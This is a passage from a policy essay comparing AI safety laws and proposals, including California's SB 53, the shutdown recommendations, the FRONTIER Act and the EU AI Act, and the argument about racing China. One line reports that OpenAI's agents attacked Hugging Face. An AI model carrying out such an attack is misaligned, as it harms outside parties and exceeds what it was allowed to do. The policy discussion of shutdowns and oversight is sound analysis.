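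METR's embedded team is well placed to answer this objection. It could publish when Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, when it actually began, and how it used its newest models during the 14 days. OpenAI and Google would then have much better evidence of Anthropic's restraint than an essay by its chief executive, and would have to decide whether to show the same restraint.

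## Rules for every developer, and the argument about China

Anthropic's six-week delay leaves its rivals free to keep training, but a law could make them all wait. If a thorough safety test takes six weeks, a company that runs it alone gives up most of the median lead on Epoch's index. If the law requires every company to run the test, they all release six weeks later and none falls behind because of it.

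A rule has this effect only if it sets the level of care itself, for example with a minimum standard of testing, a waiting period or a limit on some kinds of research. If companies only have to publish their safety frameworks, each still chooses its own level of care, and the careful ones are still at a disadvantage. Such a rule can discourage ambitious promises, because a company risks a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one. Disclosure mostly helps by showing lawmakers and customers what the companies do.

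### What California requires now

Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of large models. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the California Legislature's summary, so the law covers models even before their public release. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat,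 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also sets a high threshold for which incidents developers must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was injured or killed.

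In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks on AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess whether AI systems are safe. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to speed up the implementation of both laws and recommend further changes.

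### The November report

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns.

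UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) describes how a shutdown would work:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order takes effect at once.
3. The developer can challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
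4. Officials lift the order when the danger has passed. The state's emergency office then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

This power could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but it would do little about ordinary competition. A company that skips a month of testing can release its model a month sooner, and it risks an order only if the model then causes an emergency. The state also couldn't recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

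The baseline standards would do more, because they would apply before anything went wrong. Their value depends on the auditors who check compliance. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report therefore recommends licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them, so that companies can't pick lenient ones.

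A cap on recursive self-improvement would do the most to protect a careful company, because a company that kept people in charge of its research would no longer fall behind one that didn't. But the cap would be hard to define. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor without human input. A company could avoid a cap written that way by having someone approve each step without checking it. Another recommendation would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give the state something to measure.

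The remaining recommendations mostly concern information. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former staff. None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

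### Other laws and proposals

The table compares six other sets of rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Whom they bind | Main duties | Can they stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for developers of general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
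| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's SB 53 | No; penalties only |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published on 19 November, without full text | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for the biggest | Audits, incident reports, disclosure about self-improvement | Under the July version, yes, in an emergency; also fines |
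| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency | Emergency power to stop dangerous models; also fines |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September; voluntary | The five companies and Nvidia | Internal controls, outside auditors | No, and no penalties |

The EU has the strongest rules already in force. Its fines grow with a company's annual turnover, so Anthropic could owe about $2 billion if it earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a year. The rules require companies to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But the EU's power to recall models wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States and using it internally.

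The FRONTIER Act would cover companies' internal use of their models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with fresh findings. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. The fine alone might not stop a company in a close race, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

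The July version is much weaker in ordinary times. The biggest developers must hire a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a model likely to cure diseases justifies a great deal of danger. But if a rival will offer a similar model two months later, hurrying gains the public only two months of those benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models.

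Auditors also need reliable ways to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its main requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Any law that relies on audits has the same problem. But a regulator that waits for better tests may have no standard to enforce while the models improve.

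### Federal law against state law

Most of the political fight is about whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. An early draft of the federal bill would have preempted state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework proposed so far but harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

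The July bill would have overridden state laws on fewer subjects, but with no time limit. It would have immediately blocked new state requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though its own system of verifiers could take years to build. Trahan's November revision instead sets a minimum standard and lets stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't signed on to her changes. The SAFE AI Act, also sponsored by members of both parties, would set a minimum standard too. Co-sponsor Don Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

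Companies can fairly complain about 50 different sets of state rules. But a national minimum standard would still remove much of the disadvantage that careful developers face, because every developer would have to meet it. A strict state law would reduce that disadvantage further only if it applied to every company that did business in the state, wherever the company trained its models.

Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members in January. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, is most hopeful about measures that both parties already support, such as making companies protect their models from theft and tightening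 controls on chip exports to China. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. A security rule would apply equally to all five companies, but neither it nor tighter export controls would set a minimum standard for safety testing.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, which METR thinks Anthropic's models already have. Pramila Jayapal wants companies to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Her plan would also forbid cross-ownership between companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's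 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If that covered Google's stake in Anthropic, it would remove one of the few arrangements that give a developer a reason not to mind a rival winning.

A federal rule also has to treat the companies alike. The government's AI evaluators work at a supposedly independent centre in the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If companies suspect that a friend of the president will get an easier test, they will have the same reason to hurry as before.

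### What the companies lobbied for

All five companies have backed some form of regulation, but they tend to support a rule less the more it requires beyond what they already do.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and it was already publishing most of what the law requires. In the autumn of 2026 it gave members of Congress a draft bill that provides for outside reviews and incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it threatened to soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would still have to ask a federal judge, which makes the draft weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary act first. The draft would also override some state laws.

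By 30 November Dario Amodei was asking for more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline includes risk assessments before training and internal use, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, and the waiting period before new models help build their successors. These rules would require Anthropic's competitors to take steps that Anthropic says it has partly taken already. That suits its business, and it is also what a careful company should want from a law.

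OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or European safety arrangements as complying with California's rules. It published its federal blueprint in June 2026 and in September called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that favours a light national framework over state laws.

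Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wants one national standard. This year the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

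xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Elon Musk had supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, but xAI later sued to block Colorado's AI law. The state replaced that law before any court ruled. The electronic-privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

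The White House has lobbied too. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Would slower American companies give China the lead?

Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is competition with China, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, shares part of the worry. The argument is that Chinese developers are close behind, that they would keep going if the Americans slowed down, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of racing.

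Epoch AI's average gap of seven months supports the first step, but it leaves room for some delay. A single six-week test would use up about a fifth of the gap. Amodei's longest waiting period, 90 days, would use up nearly half of it if it applied once. If it stopped all progress for 90 days after every six-month generation, the Americans would progress at two-thirds of their old pace and lose the lead after 21 months. The lead would actually shrink more slowly, because companies could keep improving their models by other means while they waited.

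The gap between released models may also understate the American lead, since Anthropic withheld Mythos for months. Benchmark scores may overstate the progress of developers that train on the leading models' answers, because this training helps a model do well on familiar tasks without teaching its developer how to build the next model.

A lead in AI is worth much less if someone can steal the models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the trained parameters, from American companies. If it is, faster training by those companies also gives China better models, and a law requiring stronger security before further training would protect the American lead even if it slowed the companies down.

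If the US government fears losing its lead to China, withholding advanced chips would probably do more to protect that lead than excusing American companies from a few weeks of safety testing. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, more than four times as many as xAI installed in its first two rounds of building at Colossus. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

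The second step assumes that China wouldn't slow down. China's controls on public chatbots are stricter than anything in American federal law. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the 2023 rules don't cover models that a developer keeps from the public, so they wouldn't limit automated research inside a Chinese company.

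In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on superintelligence, according to Axios. These give the two governments a way to warn each other but don't limit what either can build, so they are evidence that China will talk but don't show that it would accept a limit.

### If both sides can lose

The usual reply to the third step is that an AI nobody can control would threaten both Americans and Chinese, whoever built it. In Grace's terms, the contest is then a stag hunt, where each side should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

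The reply is strong when loss of control is the main danger. It is weaker for someone who thinks both governments could control their AI and fears what China would do with it. Suppose slowing down cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent, but made China 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead. Slowing down would then be better only if a Chinese lead were less than a quarter as bad as a disaster. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about China often disagree about one of them without saying which. Keeping chips from China would shrink the 20-point increase, and good safety research during the delay would lower the chance of disaster further.

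An agreement that both sides could check would avoid most of this trade-off. It would need several things:

- **A limit both can measure.** A limit on training compute would have to fall as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result fell to a third each year, a secret project would need only a ninth as much after two years.
- **A record of large data centres.** Inspectors could compare declared sites with chip sales and electricity use. Nvidia plans to require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and similar checks could help to find hidden ones.
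- **Inspections that protect secrets.** Each side would have to show what its chips were doing without handing over its model or methods. Anthropic was reluctant to publish even METR's detailed estimates of its pace, so it would be far more wary of Chinese inspectors.
- **Quick detection.** A side that is seven months ahead can afford to take three months to discover cheating. If the two are level, a three-month delay could give the cheat a three-month lead.
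- **A known response.** Each side would need to know what it could do about a violation. Wiblin suggests that tighter chip controls would strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty, and it could also threaten to restore them if China cheated.

The United States would also have to be able to keep its commitments under an agreement with China. No US law currently gives the government clear power to stop a private company from training a dangerous model, so the government would struggle to promise China that all five companies would comply.
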